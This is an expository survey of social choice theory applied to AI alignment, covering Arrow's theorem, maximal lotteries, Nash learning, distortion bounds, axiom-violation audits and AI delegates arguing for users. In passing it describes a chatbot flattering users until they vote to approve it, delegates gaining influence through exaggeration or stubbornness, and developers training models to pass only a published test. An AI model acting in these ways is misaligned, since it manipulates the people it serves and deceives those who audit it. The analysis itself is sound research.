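If one aggregation rule satisfied every reasonable axiom, developers would have no excuse for picking whichever rule elects their favourite. No such rule exists. Arrow's theorem shows this for rules that turn rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. In its modern form, it has five conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible profile.
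- Its result is a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B (unanimity).
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on where anyone puts C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the result always follows.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. It fails to produce one in the earlier cycle, where three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB.

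The same cycle helps to explain how a dictator arises. Any rule that returns a ranking here must go against two of the voters on at least one pair. Suppose it ranks A above C, although only the first voter prefers A to C. By independence, it must rank A above C whenever the first voter prefers A to C and the other two disagree. Now suppose the first voter ranks A over C over B, while the other two put C first and order A and B however they like. The rule still ranks A above C, and unanimity puts C above B, so A must rank above B. The first voter's preference for A over B therefore prevails, whatever the other two think of that pair. Repeating this step gives the first voter control of every pair. With more voters, a similar argument narrows the group in control to one member.

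Most practical methods give up independence. The Borda count does, which is why 40 people in an earlier example could make B overtake A just by moving C up their ballots.

### Does the theorem rule out democratic alignment?

Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that, because of Arrow's theorem, no unique voting rule can align an AI system through RLHF while treating all annotators equally.

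Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments as much as to chatbots. It shows only that every rule breaks a condition for some combinations of individual rankings, not that every rule gives bad results. Reward learning with unrestricted scores ranks responses as the Borda count does, so it breaks only one of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Breaking that condition is a defect, but it doesn't make a process undemocratic.

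Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that unanimity can conflict with letting even two people control their own private affairs. Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce a conflict, because one annotator's favourite statement meets all the conditions. An adaptation of Sen's original example does produce one. Suppose a chatbot could write explicit fiction for Ruth only, for Tom only, or for neither. Ruth prefers neither, but would rather read it herself than let Tom read it. Tom's first choice is for Ruth only to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is neither. If Ruth controls her own reading, "neither" beats "Ruth only". If Tom controls his, "Tom only" beats "neither". But both prefer "Ruth only" to "Tom only", so every option loses to another.

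Few people would solve this by making Ruth read the story. It seems better to let each user decide, and to accept violating unanimity when people's preferences concern someone else's private choices. A chatbot can easily do this because it can answer each user differently. Sen's theorem shows only that some sets of preferences produce a conflict, so it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension".

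### Ways around Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid the conflict is to limit the range of preferences. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, as in the earlier vote on error rates, cycles can't occur and majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions. In that vote, three of the five voters preferred the median, 3%, to any higher number, and three preferred it to any lower one. With three options, single-peaked preferences require one that nobody ranks last, but in the ABC, BCA, CAB cycle, every option is last on someone's ballot. This approach suits numerical thresholds but rarely suits chatbot answers, which differ in many ways at once.

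Another approach is to collect more than rankings. If we know how much each option is worth to each voter, we can rank the options by their totals. The order of A and B then depends only on what voters say about A and B, and no dictator is needed. However, voters have to report these values honestly, and the values have to be comparable between people. Halpern and colleagues describe some less demanding sources of information, such as how long annotators take to choose, or their favourite out of three responses instead of two.

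Conitzer and colleagues point out that a theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that choose a single option, so the problem remains even though a chatbot needs just one reply. They also mention a huge literature on weakening Arrow's conditions, as every working voting system in effect does.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the conflict either. In Qiu's sampling model, people are interchangeable, so none of them can be a dictator. Qiu proves that when issues have at least three outcomes, no rule can satisfy versions of unanimity and independence as well as a convergence condition. That condition requires the rule to settle on one ranking of two outcomes as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split between them.

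This result assumes that every combination of rankings is available. A second theorem, which doesn't require that assumption, shows that the impossibility depends on whether the available combinations allow a certain kind of cycle. For example, a jury may refuse to punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one. It can then always make the sentence for the small burglary more lenient, but not always harsher. A one-way limit like this can remove the cycle. Qiu suggests that a language model's built-in tendencies may restrict its outputs in similar ways.

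Qiu's convergence condition excludes rules that keep choosing at random when there is a clear majority. Without that condition, one more way to avoid the conflict between the axioms is to let the result be a set of probabilities.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Suppose 30% of people rank three answers A over B over C, 45% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Mishra uses these figures to show that voting rules disagree. Plurality picks B, while instant-runoff voting eliminates C and picks A. (The paper attributes the winners the wrong way round.) The head-to-head contests form a cycle:

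- A beats B by 55 to 45, a margin of 10.
- B beats C by 75 to 25, a margin of 50.
- C beats A by 70 to 30, a margin of 40.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats in expected margin. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. A therefore gets 50%, B 40% and C 10%.

If a rival always answers A, the lottery loses by 10 when it answers B, which happens 40% of the time, and wins by 40 when it answers C, which happens 10% of the time. The expected margin is −4 + 4 = 0. It is also zero against a rival that always answers B or one that always answers C, so no mixture of the three can do better.

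Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. They then look for the policy π (the probabilities with which the model gives each response) that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In practice, the language model trains against versions of itself, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this method and its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

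The main advantage of maximal lotteries is that the model doesn't have to rank the answers when majority preferences form a cycle. On these ballots, the Borda scores are 85 for A, 120 for B and 95 for C, so a model that maximised the fitted reward would always answer B, although 55% of people prefer A to B. Maximal lotteries also satisfy unanimity and choose a Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. *Jackpot!* adds that they are the only random rule that meets probabilistic versions of the key conditions of Arrow's theorem.

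The adapted version of independence is weaker than the original because it guarantees only that removing an answer the lottery never gives changes nothing. If we remove C, which the lottery gives 10% of the time, A's probability rises from 50% to 100% because A beats B, even though nobody's view of A and B has changed.

Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity. Suppose 35 people rank three answers ABC, 30 rank them BCA, 25 CAB and 10 BAC. The model gives A 62.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 25%. If the last ten people switch to ABC, the model gives A less often, even though more people rank it first. A falls to 50% and B to 10%, while C rises to 40%. This happens because A now beats B by a larger margin, so the lottery must give more weight to C, the only answer that beats A.

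### Majority rule against fair shares

A lottery might seem likely to protect minorities, but a maximal lottery spreads its probability only when no option beats all the others. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a share and always elect the Condorcet winner. The proof takes two lines:

1. If 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner and must get probability 1, so B gets 0.
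2. Proportional alignment requires B to get at least α × 0.49, which is greater than 0.

This conflict exists even when we know everyone's preferences exactly, so better data can't remove it. A developer can only choose how to balance the two aims. With b = 10 in Kim and colleagues' adjustable rule, the larger side's answer appears 92% of the time in a 60/40 split but only 56% of the time in a 51/49 split. This seems a sensible compromise, since a narrow majority is a weak reason to exclude the smaller side's answer entirely.

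A different conflict appears when scores must be weighted sums of features. Ge and colleagues proved that, under this constraint, no rule that uses only the winner of each head-to-head contest can guarantee unanimity, although Copeland's rule does so in ordinary elections. Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity avoids the conflict by also using a list of the pairs that all voters rank the same way.

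### The methods side by side

On Mishra's ballots, random dictatorship (following one randomly drawn voter) selects A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. Kim and colleagues' rule gives the same probabilities because each answer's support in its worst head-to-head contest happens to equal its share of first-place votes. Under Copeland's rule, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie.

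The table shows which axioms each method satisfies. "Yes" means the axiom holds for every profile, and "no" means at least one counterexample exists.

| Method | Monotonicity | Unanimity | Condorcet winner always wins | Clone robustness | Proportionality | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, unrestricted scores | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reward learning, weighted sums | No | No | No | No | No | No |
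| Maximal lotteries | No | Yes | Yes | Exact copies only | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity | First place yes, lower places unknown | Yes | If some weights allow it | No | No | No |

Reward learning passes unanimity in the first row because each response has its own score. In the second row, the scores are weighted sums that share the same weights, so fitting the other comparisons can reverse a pair that everyone ranks the same way, as in the earlier six-response example. The second row also fails every axiom that the first row fails, because with enough features a weighted sum can give each response its own score.

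Small examples are enough to fill in the clone column for the last three methods. Random dictatorship passes, because anyone whose favourite was A will still favour some version of A, so the total for A doesn't change. Kim and colleagues' rule fails, because adding paraphrases of B cut A's share in the earlier 60/40 example. Copeland's rule also fails. If the tie-break picks A in the three-way tie above, adding two copies of C makes B the outright winner, because B then beats three answers. Leximax Copeland gives the same result when the features allow every ranking, and in that case the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it is also open to manipulation.

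Random dictatorship satisfies the most axioms, and Wojtowicz and colleagues make it the central example in their study of strategy-proof alignment. Satisfying the most axioms doesn't make it the best method, because it requires knowing each person's favourite, ignores second choices and would sometimes let a person with dangerous views decide.

The row for maximal lotteries describes the exact rule. Nash learning only approximates it, so a trained model could violate axioms that the rule satisfies.

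### Distortion as a rival yardstick

A table of passes and failures treats a rule that breaks an axiom slightly in the same way as one that breaks it badly. Distortion instead measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it sees only limited information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to training from human comparisons. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and welfare is the average utility. Then

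distortion = highest achievable welfare ÷ welfare under the method

for the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the method can lose half the welfare.

People choose the better response more reliably when the difference matters more to them. The chance of choosing y over z is σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)), where σ is the same curve as in reward learning. The number η (eta) measures how consistently people follow their utilities. If each person makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

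D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses.

Comparisons can fail to show which response has the highest welfare. Suppose η = 5 and there are many responses. One special response is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the other 80%. Each of the other responses is worth nothing to the 20% and 0.1 to the 80%. The minority almost always choose the special response, while the majority choose against it only 62% of the time because they care so little. It therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons, like every other response. No method can identify it from the comparisons, even though its welfare is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08.

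Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, D. The proof relies on two slopes. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = ¼, and its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(L × u − ℓ × v)

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives

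0 ≤ L × (welfare of the Nash policy) − ℓ × (highest welfare)

so the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals D.

RLHF has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. If training can move the model without limit, RLHF's distortion is at most D². For large η, it is at least about η, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF, upper limit |
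|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its original version. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the comparisons involve a response c that the original model hardly ever gives. Training fits those comparisons well but gets the other two responses, a and b, wrong, and these are the only choices that matter because the limit stops the model from giving c often. The example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without one.

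These are worst cases, and they depend on what is assumed about how people choose. In the older theory, where people always choose the response they prefer, the Borda count and every rule that elects Condorcet winners have infinite distortion. Plurality is then the best deterministic rule, though Gölz and colleagues say social choice theorists widely disregard it.

High average welfare can also hide a group that does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee D to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Their method gives different responses to members of different groups, so it requires knowing who belongs to which. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This improvement is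 useful for personal assistants, but not for a rule that must be the same for everyone. The list also has to exist before training, and if the smallest group is a tenth of the size, the same guarantee takes about ten times as many comparisons.

### When welfare should come first

Welfare never conflicts with unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers also has the higher total. It can conflict with majority rule and proportionality. The case for welfare is stronger when gains and losses can be compared between people and a minority has much more at stake. It is also strong for frequent, minor decisions, such as how long answers should be, because people who lose on one question will probably gain on another. It is weaker when a decision could take away a basic right, or when people accept losing only because everyone had an equal vote. Total welfare also ignores how benefits are shared.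 In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same total as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

Even the best guarantee doesn't ensure that a minority with a lot at stake will win. In the earlier vote on a screen-reader format, 10 blind users needed the format and 90 other people found it slightly slower. If the format is worth 1 to each blind user, its absence is worth 0.05 to each of the others, and η = 5, the format wins 49.3% of comparisons. Nash learning would reject it, although it offers more than twice the welfare. The guarantee still holds, because it allows losses of this size. To get a better result, the developer would have to measure people's stakes or give the blind users more weight.

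### Choosing axioms by type of decision

Since no method has every property, a designer can begin with the kind of decision and ask which failure would do the most harm.

| Decision | Most important properties | What to give up | Possible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of stories or images | Proportionality, clone robustness | Condorcet winner | Random dictatorship, or Kim and colleagues' rule with similar answers grouped |
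| A prohibition that applies to everyone | Unanimity, majority support, the same result every time | Proportionality | A yes/no vote with a fixed threshold |
| A numerical safety limit | Strategy-proofness | Sensitivity to strong feelings | The median |
| A list of principles | Justified representation | Selecting only the most popular principles | The method of equal shares |
| A service that some people need much more than others | Welfare, participation | Equal weights | A weighted Borda count |

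Some of these choices are debatable. A designer who feared manipulation more than lost welfare might prefer a weighted median for the last row if the decision could be reduced to one number. Maximal lotteries are a reasonable choice for contested questions with several acceptable answers, but not for prohibitions, because when majority preferences form a cycle, the rule enforced would vary from one conversation to the next.

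Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. This would let outsiders check which axioms the developer gave up. Mishra also suggests that all developers could agree on one rule, which would make their models easier to compare. But using one rule for every decision would be a mistake, because the random variation that gives minorities a fair share of a chatbot's stories would make its safety rules useless.

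## Measuring how often a working system breaks an axiom

Even if a developer publishes the voting rule behind a chatbot, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot satisfies the rule's axioms, because a trained model only approximates the rule. A proof that it satisfies participation, for example, would have to cover every question, every combination of voters' statements and every reply the model might give. Bachmann and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand such a proof, and note that even much simpler voting rules satisfy some basic properties only "most of the time". They propose measuring the rate at which a system breaks an axiom, rather than requiring a proof that it never does.

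### Turning an axiom into a test

Participation is the easiest axiom to test. An auditor gives the system a question with all the voters' statements and records the reply, then removes one voter's statement and asks again. If that voter prefers the second reply, taking part has made them worse off, which counts as a violation. (The formula for participation in Bachmann and colleagues' paper has the two replies the wrong way round, so an auditor who copied it would count every violation as a pass.)

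Suppose the auditor has 200 test profiles, each with a question and statements from 10 stakeholders. Removing each stakeholder in turn gives 2,000 checks. If 60 of them are violations, the rate is 3%. When the checks are independent, the standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0038

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.3% to 3.7%. A perfect score would not prove that the system satisfies the axiom. With no violations in 2,000 checks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 in a million.

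The test is easy to run if the voters' statements are part of the system's instructions, because the auditor can delete one voter's statements. If the statements entered through training, someone has to retrain the model without them. With the same 10 stakeholders throughout, the test requires 11 models, one trained on everyone's statements and one for each stakeholder left out. With 1,000 annotators it requires 1,001, so an auditor would probably have to remove whole groups at a time.

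Unanimity and majority rule are harder to test because a violation depends on a reply that the system could have given but didn't. Nobody can check every possible reply, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to sample other possible replies and check whether everyone, or a majority, prefers one of them to the actual reply. The other is to have stakeholders suggest alternatives. Sampling can easily miss violations. If one possible reply in 100 is unanimously better, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one, and the auditor needs about 300 for a 95% chance.

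The other shortcut, which Bachmann and colleagues consider more practical, is to compare the actual reply with the one the system gives without public input. If everyone prefers the reply without input, the input has done harm. This test needs only one extra reply per question, but a system could pass it by improving slightly on the reply without input, even if it missed another reply that everyone likes far more.

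### What can distort the rate

A chatbot that ignores its voters and gives a different random reply each time satisfies participation. But if an auditor compares one reply generated with a voter's statement and one generated without it, the voter will prefer the second about half the time, and the auditor will record a violation rate of about 50%.

To correct for random variation between runs, the auditor can also run the system twice with nothing removed and count how often a voter prefers the second reply. Only violations above that rate are evidence of a problem. To find out whether a particular voter loses by taking part, the auditor has to average over many runs. Suppose voters' satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The auditor then needs about 800 replies with the voter's statement and 800 without it to distinguish an average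 loss of 0.02 from chance. The whole test would need about 1.8 million replies.

The checks may not be independent either, because the 10 checks in a profile all use the same original reply. If the 60 violations came from six profiles in which all 10 checks failed, the auditor would have only 200 independent observations, and the interval would widen to between 0.6% and 5.4%. If all 60 concerned the same stakeholder, then in 30% of cases that person would lose by taking part, while the other nine never would. An overall rate of 3% would not show this, so auditors should also report the rate for each person or group.

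The model that judges which reply each voter prefers also introduces error. Suppose it misses a fifth of real violations and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. A true rate of about 1.3% would then appear as 3%, and about 40 of the 60 reported violations would be false. Asking the voters themselves about some of the pairs would show how often the model is wrong and let the auditor adjust the result.

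The rate also depends on which cases the auditor counts. If 10 of 1,000 profiles contain a unanimous preference and the system goes against it in five, the violation rate is 0.5% of all profiles but 50% of the profiles where the axiom applies. This choice matters especially for unanimity, because most real elections have no pair of candidates that every voter ranks the same way.

### Measurements on elections and on reward learning

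Researchers have already made such measurements for voting rules, which are much easier to test than chatbots. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often rules for electing committees break axioms on real ballots and on many kinds of simulated ones, from identical rankings to completely random ones. The results of many rules depended heavily on the kind of electorate. They studied only axioms they could check from a single set of ballots and its result, which excludes participation and monotonicity.

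One axiom, local stability, forbids a committee if a large enough group of voters all prefer some candidate outside it to every member. Sometimes every possible committee breaks this axiom, so even the best rule would have a violation rate above zero. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the lowest rate achievable on the same data.

Counting how often a rule breaks an axiom treats a narrow failure like a severe one. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) instead score each result from 0 to 1. To score independence of irrelevant alternatives, they remove each candidate in turn, run the rule again and count how many swaps of neighbouring candidates would restore the original order. The score is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it reverses every time.

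The other score extends the unanimity axiom to majorities. Let M be the share of voters who agree with the final ranking on the pair of options where agreement is lowest. The score is 1 if M is at least half, and M ÷ (1 − M) otherwise, so it falls to 0 only when the ranking contradicts a unanimous preference.

Sana and colleagues applied both scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections. The table shows the results for one ward with five candidates. 2-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates, and 3-approval gives one to each of the top three. The single transferable vote eliminates weak candidates and transfers their votes, like instant-runoff voting, but it can elect several winners.

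| Rule | Independence score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3-approval | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2-approval | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Removing each of the five candidates in turn can cause at most 30 swaps, so the Borda count's 0.93 corresponds to two swaps and the single transferable vote's 0.73 to eight. A majority score of 0.44 means the final ranking goes against about 69% of voters on at least one pair. All five rules still put the same candidate first, so they differ only in the lower places.

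The Borda count most often scored highest in the Scottish elections, although it fails independence in theory. This is mildly encouraging for reward learning, which ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count when scores are unrestricted. But most of these elections had six to nine candidates, and a chatbot has far more possible replies. Sana and colleagues also warn that stability and respect for majorities can conflict with proportionality, which the single transferable vote is meant to provide.

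Another useful test is whether the result depends on who happened to take part. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, split voters randomly into two groups, apply the same rule to each and measure how much the two rankings differ. They then choose the rule with the smallest difference. In 21 of 25 US city elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves, but it was not always the same rule. When they split the review scores for 119 telescope proposals, the halves disagreed on about 36% of pairs even under the best method, averaging the scores. Annotators are also a small sample of the public, so a developer could run this test on its own comparison data. A rule that ignored everyone would always give both halves the same ranking, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike.

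Choosing a rule this way can introduce a new violation. In one example from Berker and colleagues, the method chooses between plurality and a rule that ranks options by how few people put them last. Both rules are monotone, but when a fifth of the voters move option *b* up one place, the method switches from one rule to the other and *b* falls from second to third. They report that such violations of monotonicity were typically rare on both simulated and real data. Auditors should still test the whole procedure and not only the rules it uses, because the procedure can violate an axiom that each rule satisfies.

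*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a reward-learning simulation of the six-response example in which fitted scores contradict a unanimous preference. It compared standard reward learning, using a weighted sum of features, with leximax Copeland subject to unanimity. Each method ran 30 times with between five and 2,000 comparisons per pair.

Standard reward learning violated unanimity and pairwise majority consistency more often as the data grew, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it violated both in all 30 runs. Leximax Copeland never violated unanimity, and with 100 or more comparisons per pair it never violated pairwise majority consistency either. But both methods ranked the same response first, the one the minority liked least, so a system that gave only its top response would give the same one under either method.

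The 100% rate confirms the theorem but doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the simulation used responses chosen to produce a failure. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that with two features and three responses that don't lie on a straight line, the failure can't occur if the data are complete. The same method can therefore have a violation rate of 0% or 100%, depending on which test is chosen.

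### When AI delegates argue for people

Auditors can also measure influence directly, by testing how much a person's input changes the result. This is especially useful when AI delegates interview people and then argue on their behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where such delegates already deliberate for their users. Delegates could let people take part in far more decisions than they have time for, but they might also give some people more influence than others.

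*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In each discussion, five participants contributed in turn while another model drafted and revised a policy. The first experiment used simulated people, whose delegates wrote rules for large teams of AI agents in 1,000 discussions. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it in the policy of a group they hadn't joined 69% of the time. Most of the apparent success therefore didn't depend on their taking part.

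The delegates agreed so easily that the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which each group divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one a person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Someone who wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and gets 25/25/25/25 has a similarity of 80, because the differences add up to 40.

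The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions, again with simulated people, and randomly varied the delegates' instructions, speaking order and underlying models. Delegates had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their person's preferences in numbers or spoke later. Making delegates more analytical had no significant effect. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large gained the least.

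A second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, confirmed the effects of the instructions and speaking order and showed their size. Similarity averaged 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups that discussed the same topic, a difference of 6.2 points.

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 points |
| One point less cooperative on a 10-point scale | 0.34 points |
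| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.45 points |
| Exaggerating preferences in numbers | 2.12 points |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 points |

If these effects are roughly linear, going from 5 to 100 words per message adds about 3.4 points, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about 3.1. Each increase is around half of the 6.2-point gap between a person's own group and the others.

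The effect of speaking order violates anonymity, because if the first and last speakers swapped preferences, the result would tend to move towards the last speaker's new preferences. Drawing the order at random gives everyone the same chance of a good place. Message length is harder to classify. The instruction to write more is part of what a person submits, so the process can satisfy anonymity and still give that person extra influence, as with the annotator who judged a hundred times as many pairs. Anthis and colleagues point out that some people may reasonably want a more assertive delegate because they have stronger or more detailed views. But anyone who learns that longer messages bring more influence can ask for them without having such views.

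Exaggerating, however, gained no more than giving honest numbers, and in the first set of discussions it gained significantly less. This is reassuring about one kind of lie, but the delegates had only a simple instruction to exaggerate, and an organised group could search for something that works better.

The 6.2 points also don't measure how often the system breaks the participation axiom. They are an average, so some people may have done worse by taking part, and the other groups differed by more than one person's absence. To test participation, the researchers would have to rerun each discussion without one delegate and compare the two budgets.

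Delegates can also make influence more equal. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. In the model, artificial delegates learned how absent voters usually voted and voted on their behalf. Influence became more equal, and minorities got what they wanted more often. Those delegates only voted, so they couldn't gain influence by talking more.

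In the third experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent a delegate to join the discussion for them, or gave their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model. They rated the delegate process fairer than the single model, and its fairness rating didn't differ significantly from that of direct discussion.

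These ratings show that people may accept delegates, but they can't measure whether delegates treat people equally. Each participant was the only human in an otherwise simulated group, so nobody could compare their influence with another person's. Some still noticed a weak delegate, and one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative delegates liked the delegate process more, relative to speaking for themselves, so users may prefer the behaviour that gained extra influence in the simulations. Most participants (80%) were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

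A designer could limit every delegate to the same number of words, randomise the speaking order and use the same model for every delegate. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, which would let each delegate choose when to use a fixed number of turns, but nobody has tested how this affects delegates' influence. Stubbornness would be harder to limit, since a delegate that gives in too easily doesn't represent its user well.

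### What a benchmark would need

Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that violation rates depend heavily on the test data and call for benchmarks that measure the effect of public input. A useful benchmark would take its questions from the system's real use and its preferences from the people the system affects. It would include enough disagreement to test majority rule and fair shares, and enough shared preferences to test unanimity. Cases built to cause failures are also worth including because they show what can go wrong, but their results should be reported separately because they don't measure how often failures happen.

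The benchmark should also include a system that ignores everyone, as a baseline, and measure how much replies change when people's preferences change. Caiata and colleagues trained neural networks to choose committees with few axiom violations, and the networks broke axioms less often than many established rules. Developers could use the same approach to build better systems, but they could also use it to train a model that does well only on the published test, so some of the questions would have to stay secret.

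Audits of AI systems for bias and legal compliance are becoming more common, but Bachmann and colleagues say only that their framework may lead to audit metrics based on axioms. None of the measurements above is an audit of a chatbot in public use. The easiest system to start with would be one that receives stakeholders' statements as written instructions, like the university chatbot in Bachmann and colleagues' example. If the developer gave access to the instructions, an auditor could remove one institution's statement and compare the replies without training a new model.

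## What the axioms leave out of democratic control

Even if an audit found that a chatbot almost never breaks an axiom, the public could still have very little control over it. The axioms don't cover who took part, whether the ballots reflect what matters to people, what the voters knew, or whether the company will act on the result. Critics of the social choice approach have objected on all of these points.

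### Who counts as a voter

Suppose a city wants a default top speed for driverless cars on a motorway. Five passengers want 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130 km/h, and six people who live beside the road all want 80. The median is 120 if only the passengers vote and 80 if the residents vote too. Both votes use the same rule, which is strategy-proof and treats all voters alike, so the axioms don't determine which result is legitimate.

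Baum uses driverless cars to make the same point. If a car learned to drive from its passengers, nobody else would have a say in how much it pollutes. In one study Baum cites, a car's programming changed its energy efficiency by 13%, which is a large difference across a global fleet.

Some of the people affected can't vote. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations can't answer a survey. Baum is more worried about future generations, because parents usually look after their children's interests, but people tend to care less about those who will live long after them.

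A public vote doesn't settle who gets to vote, because someone has to choose the voters for that decision too. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum reports that another researcher, Prasad, calls this problem the "democratic imposition problem". *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise concludes that social choice seems unable to settle whose values count.

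Dai (2026) ran a workshop on public feedback about AI and then described, in *Who is the public?*, three groups that researchers treat as the public. The first is an AI system's users. Their conversations show how people actually use the system, but not why they use it or what happens afterwards. Studying only users also leaves out everyone who avoids the system, which can change the findings. One speaker at the workshop showed polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

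The second group is people recruited for studies and polls. Researchers can ask them more detailed questions, but a typical academic study pays at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states. It is unclear how this affects who takes part. The third group is anyone who chooses to report a problem. Open reporting can reach people researchers would not have thought to recruit, but it probably favours those with time and a strong complaint.

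These are good reasons not to treat a fair rule as proof of a fair process, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the company, because every method has to settle who counts. Baum points out that if one person writes an AI system's ethical rules alone, only that person counts.

There are also reasonable ways to choose voters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative sample, letting people elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals could have their own representatives. When several electorates are defensible, a developer could apply the same rule to each and publish all the results. In the driverless car example, the gap between 120 and 80 would show how much the result depends on whether the residents are included.

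Bachmann and colleagues want to include everyone affected but leave open how to identify those people. They say their framework can help evaluate efforts to include marginalised people but can't replace those efforts.

### Whether preferences are the right input

A blind person who has met many inaccessible websites may no longer expect anything better. If a city asks what they want from its chatbot, they might ask for fast replies and not mention screen readers. A rule could follow this ballot perfectly and still fail them, because the ballot leaves out the screen reader support they need.

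*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available. Preferences also change as people learn, and they depend on social norms, some of which are oppressive. If a person wants different things at different times, it is unclear which preferences an AI system should follow.

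The system may even cause the change. Suppose 30% of users want a chatbot to flatter them, and it flatters everyone. After a year, this has raised the share who want flattery to 80%. A new vote would approve the chatbot's behaviour, so the chatbot would now satisfy the majority axiom. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we define alignment as satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

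People may also answer a different question from the one that matters. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what users enjoy, but not of whether the chatbot should write the stories. We might want to give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a majority vote on which answers are harmful will miss it.

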